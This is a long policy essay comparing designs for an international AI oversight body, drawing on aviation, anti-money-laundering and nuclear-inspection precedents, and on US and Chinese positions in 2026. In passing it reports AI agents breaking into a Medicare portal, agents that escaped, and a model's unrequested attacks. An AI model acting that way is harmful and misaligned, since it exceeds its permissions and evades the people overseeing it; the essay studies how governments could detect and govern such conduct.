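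The OECD already hosted GPAI's secretariat under an agreement with Canada and France that was due to end in December 2023. Talks on a new agreement failed, and the members gave themselves six more months. A working group proposed either a secretariat outside the OECD or a full merger with it. The members chose the merger in March 2024 and announced it in New Delhi on 3 July.

GPAI (2024) set out the terms for combining its work with the OECD's in a concept note. All OECD and GPAI countries, 44 according to the OECD (2024), joined on an equal footing. They decide by consensus in a plenary that meets at least twice a year. Countries that do not already pay into the OECD's budget owe €20,000 a year, down from €54,000 under the old arrangement, because one secretariat costs less than two.

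The expert centres in Montreal, Paris and Tokyo stayed outside this budget, and their own governments still pay for them. They can run projects outside the common programme under a related brand after members get three weeks to comment. The OECD therefore absorbed a secretariat, some committees and a network of experts, but no laboratories.

The GPAI merger is a poor precedent for taking over an institute like AISI, because GPAI had no unreleased models to test and few secrets to protect. AISI's testers work under British secrecy rules, and the British government would be unlikely to let them join an organisation whose other members could ask what they know. Anthropic and OpenAI signed their memoranda with Britain, and neither has to accept an international body as its new partner, so the body might inherit AISI's staff but lose access to the companies' models.

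The budget would also have to be much larger. If all of GPAI's present members paid the €20,000 fee, the total would be €920,000. Brookings estimates that a new international AI body needs at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years. That might pay for meetings and reports, but AISI's predecessor began with £100 million.

A forum absorbed by another body would also take on that body's membership rules. OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* lists 46 countries and the European Union, including the United States but not China. An applicant must adhere to the OECD's recommendation on AI, show that it promotes responsible AI grounded in human rights, be able to nominate experts, and then win the agreement of every existing member. Saudi Arabia met these conditions, so they are less strict than they sound, but only two countries have joined since the merger.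 An inclusive forum that merged into the OECD would stop being inclusive, at least for some years.

Absorption could work for the parts of the current system that resemble GPAI. The Network of national institutes has no secretariat, and the AI summits rely on each host government to provide one. A wider body could serve as the secretariat for both without needing access to any AI models.

### Auditing governments instead of companies

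Civil aviation is the best-developed example of central standards with national testing. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, writes minimum safety standards, and national authorities license pilots and certify aircraft. Since 1999 ICAO has also audited those authorities. Its auditors check whether a state has suitable laws, enough trained inspectors and a way to make sure airlines fix faults, but they don't inspect the airlines.

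Thailand failed such an audit in 2015, mainly because of how its aviation authority had certified airlines. Japan and South Korea blocked new Thai flights that spring, ICAO published a red flag in June, and the United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating in December. Thailand rebuilt its regulator and had its airlines recertified, and ICAO removed the flag in 2017. ICAO's finding mattered because other states acted on it, since ICAO cannot ground aircraft itself.

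In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) apply this model to frontier AI. They propose an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions, not companies or AI projects. Each state would pass rules that meet a common minimum, and its own regulator would deal with its companies. The organisation would check whether the rules were good enough and whether the state enforced them. It would never need to hold a model or read a dangerous test result, which is the main advantage over an agency with its own inspectors. The proposal covers only civilian AI because Trager and colleagues expect military agreements to take longer.

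The plan would enforce certification through trade. Certified states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified states, and could refuse to sell those states advanced chips. These bans could become a condition of certification. States would normally prefer to let others do the enforcing, but here a state that failed to enforce the bans would lose its own certificate, so states could avoid enforcement only by organising jointly. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a shorter summary of the plan by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggests that a few major players could start and that the trade rules would then draw in the rest.

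States without an institute could ask the organisation to monitor companies on their behalf. This deals with the cost fairly well, since a state such as Kenya or Moldova would share a team of testers with other states instead of hiring its own.

The comparison with aviation fails in three ways. A country can turn away a plane that tries to land there, but foreign users can reach an AI model over the internet. A ban on goods with AI in their supply chain would soon cover almost everything, since programmers now write much of the world's software with AI. Aviation standards are also based on a century of accident reports, while governments haven't agreed on a single capability threshold for AI. Trager and colleagues accept this last limit and say their system should apply only where states already agree on minimum rules.

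The third problem is that the United States, which makes most of the models, would fail an honest audit. Any serious standard would require a government to be able to compel a company to hand over a model for testing. As of 2026 the US government cannot, because the executive order on frontier models leaves participation to the companies. Japan could do without some Thai flights for two years, but it could not easily shut out OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at once.

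### Peer review and public lists

Governments have used a lighter version of the same method against money laundering. The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989, without a treaty. It has about 40 members and a small secretariat at the OECD. More than 200 jurisdictions have promised to follow its recommendations, most of them through regional partner bodies. Assessors from other countries visit each state and report on its laws and how well they work. The FATF publishes a list of states with serious gaps. Banks elsewhere then check customers from those states more closely or stop dealing with them, and the economic damage usually leads the states to pass new laws.

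An IPS Journal article cites FATF as proof that governments can create a body quickly when they start from what it has to do. The same article recommends two rules from the OECD's convention against bribery. Under the first, an independent technical body assesses each country and the members approve the assessment by "consensus minus one", so the country concerned cannot block its own report. Under the second, "functional equivalence", members' laws can differ if they produce comparable results.

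Both rules would suit AI. The EU compels companies to give access, while Britain asks them to. An assessor could check whether the two institutes actually get the same models at the same time. Britain would have done badly on that test in September 2026.

FATF is less useful as a model of enforcement. Its list is powerful because much international banking depends on dollars and American banks, and because Washington supports the system. An AI list without American support would put little pressure on AI companies in California. FATF's assessors can also count prosecutions, confiscated assets and reports of suspicious transactions. An assessor of AI oversight would have few such figures, and a country with no reported incidents might be very safe or might be failing to detect them. The small group that founded FATF also wrote rules for everyone else, which is the kind of arrangement that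 supporters of an inclusive forum object to.

### One questionnaire for every government

A small piece of the central-standards design already exists. In October 2023 the G7's Hiroshima process produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework for the code. Companies answer a common questionnaire about how they identify risks, test models, protect them and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. According to Brookings, the support group for the process had 53 member countries in 2024, including Kenya, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates.

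The framework saves work because a company writes one report that any government can read, and it leaves existing agreements intact. But a ministry could not use it to find out whether a new model can attack a hospital, because companies describe their own practices, nobody at the OECD tests whether the descriptions are true, and the questions are more about the organisation as a whole than any particular model.

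An inclusive body could take over the questionnaire and ask national institutes that had tested a company's models whether their findings were consistent with the company's answers. For each answer, an institute would report only "consistent", "not consistent" or "not tested", without revealing its methods or any dangerous details. This would take almost no extra work, and even if many entries were "not tested", other governments would learn which answers the institutes had not checked.

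Common rules do not give every institute an equal role, however. Adan and colleagues separate authority over the design of a test from authority over the infrastructure it runs on, such as computing power, funding and access to models. In the Network's joint tests, they place the EU AI Office among those that ran tests others had designed. They also found, in twelve AI evaluation projects in Africa, that control of the design without control of the infrastructure produced partial independence at most. Under central standards, small institutes might run a test without a say in what counts as a failure, or help write a test and then have to wait for a company to let them use it. Seats on the standards committee would address the first problem, but the second requires access, which a standard cannot secure unless states legally require companies to provide it.

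### Accepting another institute's word

Under mutual recognition, OpenAI could submit a model to the UK's AISI, and Canada and Singapore would accept the result without repeating the work. *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, a 2026 paper, describes promoting such recognition as one of the purposes of the Network of institutes. Companies would like it because each additional tester takes engineers' time before a launch and is another possible source of leaks. AISI would keep the secret part of its report, and everyone else would receive a certificate.

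In product testing, national accreditation bodies check whether laboratories are competent, and they check each other through two international associations, IAF and ILAC. A foreign regulator can then trust a report from a laboratory it has never visited. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of national arrangements, counts membership in these schemes as one sign that a country can cooperate on AI across borders. It is a weak sign, because accreditation shows that a laboratory follows its procedures, and the procedures for testing frontier models are still in dispute. The Network's first guide leaves out tests of agents and safeguards, which matter most, so nobody could yet accredit an institute to carry them out.

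States would also need to decide whether to recognise only each other's measurements or also the verdicts based on them. Canada could accept AISI's figure for GPT-6 Astra's unrequested attacks as correct and still disagree with Britain about whether such a model should go on sale. States need a shared method to recognise each other's measurements, and a shared threshold as well to recognise verdicts. Governments have been trying to agree on thresholds since Seoul.

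Aviation shows how mutual recognition can go wrong. Under the 1944 Chicago Convention, states recognise each other's airworthiness certificates if the standards behind them meet ICAO's minimum. Most of the world therefore relied heavily on the American regulator's approval of the Boeing 737 MAX, and that regulator had left much of the certification work to Boeing employees. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. China grounded the plane the day after the second crash, and the American regulator did so two days later, after most other regulators. European officials insisted on their own review before letting it fly again.

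Frontier AI testing would have the same weak point, because the institute with the best access would often be in the company's home country, where the government also wants the company to succeed. Requiring at least one foreign institute to take part in each test would reduce this risk but give up some of the savings. AI is also harder to certify and investigate than aircraft. An aircraft type changes slowly after approval, but a company can alter a model or its filters in an afternoon, so a certificate would have to name the exact version and lapse when the company changes it. After a crash, investigators can examine the wreckage, but the only evidence of a model's failure may be in its developer's logs.

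Mutual recognition also depends on the first institute being willing to share its evidence. If the US government tests a model under a classified process and tells Britain only that the model is acceptable, Britain has to trust that judgement without being able to check it.

### Two inspectors at one plant

Separate bodies can also work side by side under agreed rules, as nuclear inspectors have done for decades. Euratom, the European nuclear community, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) both date from 1957. Euratom's inspectors already checked civil nuclear material in the member states when the Non-Proliferation Treaty required most of those states to accept IAEA inspectors too. The Europeans did not want every plant to be fully inspected twice. Under a 1973 agreement, the IAEA takes account of Euratom's work but must be able to reach its own conclusions. Since 1992 the two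 have shared equipment and laboratory analysis and tried to avoid sending two inspectors where one is enough.

Argentina and Brazil had each run a secret enrichment programme and suspected the other. In 1991 they founded a joint agency, ABACC, which sends each country's inspectors to the other's plants. The two governments share its costs. That December they signed an agreement with ABACC and the IAEA, and IAEA inspectors now work alongside ABACC's.

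Nuclear inspections have been possible even where a country wanted to protect trade secrets. In 2004 Brazil refused to show the IAEA the centrifuges at its new enrichment plant in Resende, saying the design was proprietary. The two sides agreed on a procedure that let inspectors track the uranium without fully seeing the machines.

For frontier AI, the equivalent would be an international observer inside a national test. AISI would run the model as it does now. The observer would choose a sample of the tasks, watch AISI repeat them, compare the scores, and report to all members whether the published result was sound. The prompts and the dangerous answers would never leave AISI's computers. Britain would pay for the test, and the members would pay for the observer. AISI's existing agreements with companies could continue, but the companies would have to accept an amendment that lets the observer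 in, and some would object to observers of particular nationalities.

This is considerably better than loose coexistence, in which outsiders cannot tell whether an institute has withheld something. But AI models differ from nuclear material in a basic way, because inspectors can weigh uranium and plutonium. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb and looks for gaps of that size in the accounts. Stealing a model leaves no such gap, because the thief takes a copy. There is also no agreed unit for measuring dangerous ability. Both regional nuclear agencies covered countries that had their own nuclear plants, whereas a joint inspectorate of Norway, Finland and Kenya would have few frontier developers to inspect in those countries.

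### An agency or an internet-style network

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, defends the nuclear model in detail and proposes an International AI Agency that would grow out of the Network in five steps. National institutes would first test the next generation of models, then build secure ways to share what they learned. The AI summits would then agree on common safeguards. The agency would start to monitor compliance, at first only by checking that companies had published what they promised, and later carry out trial inspections of data centres. Like the IAEA, it would also help members to use the technology. Only states that complied could import the most advanced chips.

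Belfield answers three objections. The first is that states disagree about the danger, and he replies that the tests will produce the evidence. The second is that software is intangible, and he points to the data centres, which are expensive, easy to spot and dependent on very few suppliers. Many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three companies, compared with six to 59 for export-controlled nuclear goods. The third is that the IAEA has failed, and he notes that 178 states belong to it and accept intrusive inspections.

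The second reply is the best of the three, but it holds only while progress depends on ever larger amounts of computing power, an assumption Belfield states openly. It also addresses a different danger from the one that alarmed governments in 2026. Inspectors can find a secret training run by counting chips, but this would have revealed nothing about the agents that escaped that summer, which belonged to a well-known company with no secret data centre.

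The five steps stopped early. Institutes tested new models, but the Network's joint tests used openly available ones, and the summits moved on to other subjects before agreeing on any safeguards. Some scholars outside the Western alliances also want a centre, though a different one. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), written mostly by Chinese institutions with a co-leader from Cambridge, recommends a framework built around the United Nations.

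Komaitis (2026) wrote *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* in direct response to the Finnish–Norwegian call. He supports the call's demands for testing and incident reports but doubts the new institution. He argues that nobody runs the internet. One group of engineers writes its technical standards, regional registries hand out the numbers that identify devices, and another organisation, ICANN, coordinates domain names. In 1988 a program called the Morris worm disrupted much of the network, and the response was chaotic. Response teams then formed in many countries and sectors, and in 1990 they founded a forum, FIRST, to exchange information. The United States did not create a global cybersecurity authority. Komaitis wants AI institutes to develop as the response teams did, so that a test in London is comparable with one in Nairobi and a flaw found in one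 country becomes known in the others.

This fits the Network's work better than an inspectorate does, and it gives poorer countries a reason to build expertise for their own languages and public services. However, the internet analogy fails on the point most important for AI, which is access to evidence. When a worm hits a university, the university's own team can study the infected machines, but when an AI agent breaks into a system, the developer holds the record of what the agent was trying to do. Institutes cannot investigate that record unless the developer shares it, however many there are and however well connected they are. Komaitis calls AI far more concentrated than the internet and lists "controlled model access" among the things his network would require, but he does not explain who would make the companies grant it.

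Kerry and colleagues, who also argue for networks, mention two facts that complicate the comparison with the internet. A US agency originally appointed ICANN's board, so the internet's distributed governance began with American sponsorship. Engineers also had to add much of the internet's security later, after the damage was visible.

The two camps are closer than their titles suggest. Komaitis wants common standards and a way to accredit institutes, which would require a central body with a small remit to write the standards and do the accrediting. He rejects a body that would also supervise, but Belfield's agency would not do that until its fourth step, so both could support the same secretariat for the next few years.

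The founders of an inclusive body would soon have to decide who attends for each state, a question IPS Journal raises. The Basel Committee, which sets standards for banks, works because its members are officials with similar duties. The British AI institute is a research organisation, the American one is part of a standards agency, and most states have no working institute. Unless members agree on what kind of official to send, testers will end up meeting with diplomats who cannot interpret the test results.

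### 180 agreements or 36

Supporters of a central body often point to the number of agreements it would save. If 30 national institutes each wanted access to the models of six frontier companies, they would need 6 × 30 = 180 separate agreements. If each institute and company instead signed one agreement with a central hub, there would be 6 + 30 = 36, or 80 per cent fewer. With the Network's present ten members, the totals would be 60 and 16. The gap widens as institutes join, because each new one adds six agreements to the first system and only one to the second.

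If 30 institutes recognised each other through bilateral agreements, they would need 435 of them (30 × 29 ÷ 2), more than they would need with the companies. A single agreement that all 30 sign avoids this, which is why laboratories and airlines use multilateral arrangements.

Kerry and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from similar numbers. They see many links as a strength, citing Metcalfe's law, a rule of thumb that a network's value grows with the square of its number of members. Both calculations count connections without measuring whether anything useful passes through them.

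A company that trusts AISI may switch off its filters for the test and explain how its safeguards work. If the hub passes results to 30 governments, the same company will worry about the least careful of them and offer the hub much less. One of the 36 agreements might then be worth less than one of the 180. The hub agreement would also be harder to negotiate, because its terms have to satisfy everyone, and if it failed, all 30 institutes would lose access at once.

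The number of agreements also does not measure cost. The main expense of a test is weeks of skilled work, and signing fewer contracts does not reduce that work. Institutes save only if they stop repeating each other's tests, which they can do under mutual recognition without a hub. The figure of 180 is also hypothetical. Most governments have no access agreement, so their choice is between one agreement through a hub and none.

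### One intrusion under four designs

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent reached non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government heard about it 84 days later, on 10 September. Nobody can say exactly what another system would have done, but the designs can be compared by applying the same rule to each. Suppose a developer has 72 hours from discovery to report an intrusion, and whoever receives the report has another 24 hours to warn the country concerned.

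If the international body absorbed the existing arrangements, OpenAI would report to it, and it would warn the Australian government. If OpenAI had noticed the intrusion on the day it happened, the warning would have arrived by 22 June, 80 days earlier than it did. The body's own analysts could ask for the agent's logs and tell other members whether their health systems had the same weakness. But Australia's best AI testers would now work for the body, so the government would have fewer people of its own to judge whether the explanation made sense.

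With central standards, OpenAI would report to the American institute, which would pass the warning to its Australian counterpart and a summary to the central body. The date would still be 22 June if the United States had adopted the rule. If it had not, the central body could only criticise the United States in the next audit, perhaps a year later. Australia would keep its own experts, who could search the portal's records while they waited for OpenAI's records.

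Mutual recognition would have helped least. It covers test results, and this event fell outside any test that an institute had certified. Australia might have held a certificate for the model and known nothing about the files. The system could require a certificate to be suspended after a serious incident, and every institute that relied on it would then have to be told why. But such a review takes weeks, and the notice would go to the people who test models rather than those who run Medicare's computers.

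The 84 days passed under loose coexistence. Australia belonged to the Network, which has no duty to report incidents, and no treaty obliged OpenAI or Washington to alert Australia. Under the more organised coexistence that nuclear inspectors practise, a single notification clause could also have led to a warning by 22 June, without any new institution.

All these dates assume that OpenAI noticed at once. If it had noticed only on 1 September, the same rule would have brought the warning forward by five days, to 5 September. Faster discovery could therefore matter more than the choice of design. It depends on how closely a company watches its agents and how well the owner of a portal watches its files.

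The 96 hours are also longer than necessary. The victim of a break-in needs to know quickly which files the agent opened, whether copies exist and whether the agent still has access. None of this reveals how the model works, so OpenAI could tell Medicare directly on the first day and send the technical report to an institute afterwards. Governments could write this duty to notify victims into their agreements with companies now, and an inclusive body could later make it a common standard for countries that have no agreement.

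## Why the United States and China resist inclusive forums

An inclusive body of any design would fail to cover most frontier models without the United States and China. The United States votes against new bodies or stays outside them, and its officials say so bluntly. China votes for UN bodies and has founded an organisation of its own, but it did not sign the texts that go furthest on checking frontier models: the Seoul statement on capability thresholds, the Finnish–Norwegian call and the Paris call.

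### Opposite complaints in Paris

The United States and Britain both refused to sign the closing statement of the Paris summit in February 2025, for nearly opposite reasons.

RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* reports that Britain refused to endorse the statement because of insufficient practical clarity on global governance and concerns about national safety. RUSI took the refusal as a sign that Britain might defend the approach it had begun at Bletchley. That reading is generous, since refusing also kept Britain on Washington's side, but Britain's complaint was fair because the statement contained so little about safety.

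The American objection is harder to identify. Vice President J.D. Vance warned against heavy regulation in his Paris speech. A year later, in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) described that speech as an attempt to move the conversation from safety to opportunity. But the Paris statement had already made that move, so its few words on safety can hardly explain the American refusal to sign it. The Americans more likely disliked its language on inclusion and sustainability and the idea of governing AI globally. This is an inference from later speeches, in which Kratsios dismissed climate and equity as "ideological, risk-focused obsessions".

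Britain has since become much more ambitious. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that he wanted the G20 to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI at its November 2027 summit, as WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* reported. He wants the compact to cover human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and keeping AI away from people who would misuse it. AISI will publish details of new standards before the G20 meets in Miami, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Those standards would supply some of the practical detail that Britain found lacking in Paris.

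Britain also stayed out of the Finnish–Norwegian call, but it seems to object only to particular texts and groups of signatories, whereas the American objection is more basic.

### The American case in its own words

At a Security Council debate in September 2025, Kratsios rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI", according to Axios (2025). The United Nations summary, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, has "centralized control in global governance", which could mean that he objected only to centralized forms of global governance. He removed that doubt in New Delhi in February 2026, when he said "We totally reject global governance of AI."

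Kratsios gave several reasons in that speech. He said AI governance must be local because it has to serve the needs of particular people, and he described international efforts as either "purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". He argued that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies from competitors and keeps developing countries out of the AI economy, and that central control, even in the name of safety, makes it easier for someone to use AI for tyranny. He also complained that the UN's Global Dialogue maintained an atmosphere of fear, though it had not yet held its first session. He warned that fear could hold back AI as it had held back nuclear power, which he thinks the world abandoned for decades.

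This argument is partly reasonable, but it applies to a much stronger body than any yet founded. Safety rules can favour big companies, which can afford lawyers and testers, and a world authority with power over every advanced model would be dangerous to lose control of.

The wide use of American AI abroad also complicates the appeal to local needs. To show American success, Kratsios told his audience that a billion people use the leading American AI platforms and that more than three quarters of them live outside the United States. A decision by one American company or agency can therefore affect more than 750 million people whose governments had no part in it, and local rules in Kenya or India cannot change how a model behaves during a test in California.

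The United States accepts some joint texts. It endorsed the voluntary New Delhi declaration in the same month as Kratsios's speech. But it has opposed the UN panel, which also has no binding authority, so binding force cannot be its only concern.

President Trump's own remarks are less consistent. He told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. That month he also wrote on social media that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. On 8 November, however, CBS broadcast an interview in which he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not put the country in "a deep second position" behind China (The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*). He also said he was ready to work on them with the Democrats, who had just won the midterm elections (Financial Express' *'China has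 no guardrails'*).

Eleven days later, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump returned to the earlier position. "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI," he said, using his term for AI, according to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). In the same speech he called the technology "almost completely good" but said its bad elements needed careful management.

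These statements are consistent if Trump's main concern is who writes the rules. He could accept guardrails that he negotiates with Congress or with President Xi Jinping, and reject the same guardrails from an international body. His promise in Shenzhen of "joint guardrails" with Xi supports this reading. The phrase "anything to control or stifle" does not fit it, because taken literally it also rules out domestic limits. The statements may not reflect a settled doctrine.

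Trump's idea of a guardrail is also unusual. In a Fox News interview that September, he cited as an example his administration's decision to bar Anthropic from government contracts, although a federal judge had already ruled the ban illegal (Yeni Şafak's *Trump defends US AI guardrails, cites Anthropic blacklist*). No other government could rely on or copy such a guardrail, because it depends on what the president thinks of a company.

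### China's support for the UN and its suspicion of the West

Chinese officials present their country as a supporter of inclusive forums. In September 2026, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that China had always supported the United Nations as the "main channel" for governing AI, and that no country or company could find effective solutions alone, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). He called this "true multilateralism", a term Chinese diplomats use in contrast to American-led alliances.

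Guo added that China gives development and security equal weight. He had been harsher the day before, when responding to calls to slow down. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had just published an essay asking AI companies to slow progress, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk had agreed with him. Guo said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance (Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026)).

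This doesn't show that China objects to all restraint. In his essay, Amodei had also asked the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China so that America would stay ahead. Global Times, a state-run newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, according to Business Standard's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Chinese officials had grounds to be suspicious of the two requests together, because a slowdown hurts the leading country less than the one trying to catch up, and here the leading country also wanted to keep the other from catching up. That is a good reason to reject Amodei's terms, but it doesn't answer his warning that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months.

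China also published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on the day of Guo's first remark. The framework reviews the classification of AI risks and recommends technical countermeasures. Trump's claim that China has no guardrails is therefore an exaggeration, though these recommendations are not tests that a company must pass before a release.

China openly distrusts Western clubs. Its UN ambassador attacked exclusive "small circles" in the Security Council, and American statements about the Network of national institutes gave him a good example. Chinese officials have not made clear whether they would let outsiders examine a Chinese developer. China has supported bodies that discuss, train and report. Neither the UN bodies nor WAICO has inspectors, so China can support them without exposing its developers to inspection. Other governments can therefore learn little from that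 support about how China would respond to a body that sought access to a laboratory in Hangzhou.

### Bilateral deals and the race

The best-documented American motive is that Washington thinks it can get more by negotiating with one partner at a time. In New Delhi, Kratsios said he hoped that the pursuit of national AI capability would become "an occasion for bilateral diplomacy". He also offered potential buyers finance from several American agencies and a World Bank fund, help for their own AI companies, and volunteers from a new branch of the Peace Corps. A large power usually has more influence in bilateral talks than in a forum with 192 other states. On safety, the United States has its own agreements with the leading developers and the new incident channel with China.

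China has fewer partner countries with frontier AI companies than the United States does, so it gains more from wide meetings, where it can find support from developing countries. But it has also accepted bilateral talks, which its foreign ministry described as important for global governance. The United States has said that it prefers bilateral talks, while China's preference is inferred from its behaviour.

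Fear of delay is just as explicit. "If we don't have it, China's going to have it," Trump told CBS, and he has also said that "whoever wins AI, wins". The fear is plausible if only American companies paused to let an international body test their models. A three-month pause would then shrink their lead by up to three months, which would matter because recent Chinese open-weight models were only a few months behind in AISI's cyber tests.

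But this is an argument against slowing down alone. An inclusive forum in which China accepted the same rules would remove the disadvantage. Amodei, who also fears a Chinese lead, wrote that pacing AI worldwide "will require cooperation with China". Trump's remaining objection is the suspicion that China would sign and then cheat. How well a forum can answer that objection depends on how it verifies its members' compliance.

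### Secrets, votes and company interests

Neither Kratsios nor Trump gave secrecy as a reason for rejecting global governance, so its importance is an inference. The evidence is a joint advisory from September 2026, in which the FBI, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts at distillation. Distillation means training one model on another's answers so that it picks up some of the same abilities. China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless, said that many AI companies use distillation, and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly.

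Officials who believe the advisory will not want to give a body with Chinese members the details of how American models work. But distillation requires only the access a customer has. The forum would increase the risk only if it handled material that customers never see, such as methods for breaking safeguards or logs from internal tests. An observer who reports only whether a test was sound would see little of this. The leading Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models, so they have less to hide about how those models work. The Chinese government may care more about outsiders counting its chips or learning what AI its military uses, but it hasn't said so.

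Another likely motive is control over the agenda. The United States was heavily outvoted when the General Assembly appointed the UN panel. A government that expects to be outvoted has reason to keep AI out of bodies where every state has one vote. The US call for national self-determination is consistent with this motive but does not prove it, because a small country with no AI company could make the same call.

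The United States also has some evidence that a country with a very large economy can shape a forum's declaration without attending. Trump skipped the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit in South Korea in November 2025, yet the leaders' declaration dropped the previous year's references to multilateralism and the World Trade Organization. Analysts took this as a sign of Washington's influence, according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. The example may not carry over to AI, because it concerned trade, and the United States is the customer that most of those countries can least afford to lose.

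Xi used the same summit to promote WAICO, which he said could set rules for AI. China had already supported the UN panel and Dialogue, so it did not need another organisation to take part in discussions. The obvious gain from founding one is influence over its agenda. Lizzi C. Lee, an analyst, told the Associated Press that each side wants to stop the other from establishing "a tech chokepoint" over it. An organisation that writes technical standards could become such a chokepoint, and each government would rather host it than depend on one hosted by the other.

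The evidence conflicts most on company influence as a motive. In September Trump telephoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, while Huang was on stage at a conference. Mint's *AI oversight* reports that Trump called the fear of AI a hoax and dismissed calls for a slowdown, and that Huang replied, "We're not going to let that happen, sir". Nvidia has a clear interest in avoiding a slowdown, which would reduce its chip sales. Companies had also lobbied successfully against a 90-day government preview of their models.

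Yet other companies asked for the opposite. OpenAI wanted to report its models' misbehaviour to the federal government, and Amodei wanted outside evaluators inside the laboratories. The Mint column notes that it is rare for companies to ask for more rules and be refused. Because the companies wanted different things, their wishes alone can't explain the administration's position. It seems more likely that the administration listens to executives who already agree with it. For China, there is too little public evidence to tell whether companies shape the government's position.

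Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, reaches a compatible conclusion about forums in general. Many companies and civil society groups attend, but states still decide what goes on the agenda, what the text contains and whether anyone carries it out.

### Doubts about whether a forum would work

Kratsios called many international efforts symbolic, and Britain made a similar complaint more politely in Paris. The record partly supports them, since none of the summits has produced an enforceable obligation. Natorski finds hundreds of guides and frameworks for AI, but only a few states that participate actively and continuously in the most important ones.

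The United States helps make this objection true. A frontier AI forum without the country where most of the developers are based will produce mostly symbolic results, which American officials can then cite as a reason to stay away. A government that doubts a forum's effectiveness could instead join on condition that it does something specific, such as collecting incident reports within 72 hours. Britain is now trying roughly that with the G20. The Trump administration has not proposed such a condition for a wider body.

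A deeper reason for American resistance may be that the administration believes the risks are small, in which case even an effective forum would offer it little. The US institute gets about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of AISI's budget. That figure understates the government's total effort, because other agencies also have a role in testing. But an administration that expected severe accidents would probably spend more on its main civilian testing centre.

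### How powerful states choose among forums

Political scientists had described much of this behaviour before frontier AI became a concern. Natorski uses John Ruggie's classic definition, under which multilateralism rests on general principles of conduct that apply to strong and weak states alike. Bilateral and small-group arrangements allow exceptions, so they appeal to states powerful enough to demand exceptions.

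Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced the term "regime complex" in a 2004 article about plant genetic resources, the seeds and genes that farmers and drug companies use. Several bodies, including the UN's food organisation, the biodiversity convention and the World Trade Organization, had made overlapping rules on who owns these resources. States could therefore take an issue to whichever body was likely to give them the answer they wanted, a practice called forum shopping.

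In a 2007 article on trade disputes, Marc Busch argued that a government choosing where to complain considers the precedent as well as the verdict. In the 1990s the United States objected to Canadian measures that protected local magazines. It could have used the North American trade agreement, but it went to the World Trade Organization, where a victory would set a precedent for many more countries. A government that fears a precedent picks the smaller forum. If the United States and China agree privately on what an AI incident is, Brazil gains no right to ask OpenAI for a report, but if a UN body adopted the same definition, Brazil might be able to use it to request one.

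In *The Empire's New Clothes*, also from 2007, Eyal Benvenisti and George Downs went further and argued that powerful states fragment international law on purpose. They described four ways of doing it:

- Powerful states prefer many narrow agreements to one broad agreement, because weaker states could use a broad one to trade support across issues.
- They negotiate at single or infrequent meetings, which give weaker states little time to form lasting coalitions.
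- They avoid creating an independent secretariat or court, or keep its powers small.
- They move to another forum when the old one becomes too responsive to weaker states.

AI governance in 2026 looks much like this list. The United States handles incidents through one channel and chips through another group. The summits take place about once a year, each with a different host, and the Network has no secretariat. When the General Assembly created a permanent panel and an annual dialogue, the United States voted against appointing the panel's members and signed new agreements elsewhere.

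The resemblance does not prove intent, though, and two facts count against a purely deliberate explanation. First, other governments created much of the patchwork. Britain, South Korea, France, India and Switzerland each wanted to host a summit on its own theme, and Finland and Norway proposed another institution. Second, weaker states also shop for forums. Laurence Helfer showed in a 2004 article that developing countries unhappy with the World Trade Organization's patent rules took the subject to bodies on health, biodiversity and human rights. Kazakhstan, which helped found WAICO and also signed the Finnish–Norwegian call, is doing something similar with AI.

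The theory fits the United States best, because its officials openly oppose centralised governance. It fits China only partly, because China calls for a UN-centred system but has also founded a separate organisation outside the UN, apparently to secure a favourable forum whatever the UN does.

### A simple model of the decision to join

The motives can be put into one inequality. Suppose a power joins a forum only if

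S > qD + I

S is the safety benefit that the forum adds, and q is the chance that the rival evades the rules. D is the loss to the power if it keeps the rules while the rival evades them, so q times D is the expected loss from the rival's cheating. The letter I stands for the harm from the secrets that membership exposes.

If S = 10, D = 20 and I = 3 (invented values in arbitrary units), the power joins when 10 > 20q + 3, or q < 0.35. It stays out if it thinks there is an even chance that the rival will cheat. In general, it joins when q < (S − I) ÷ D.

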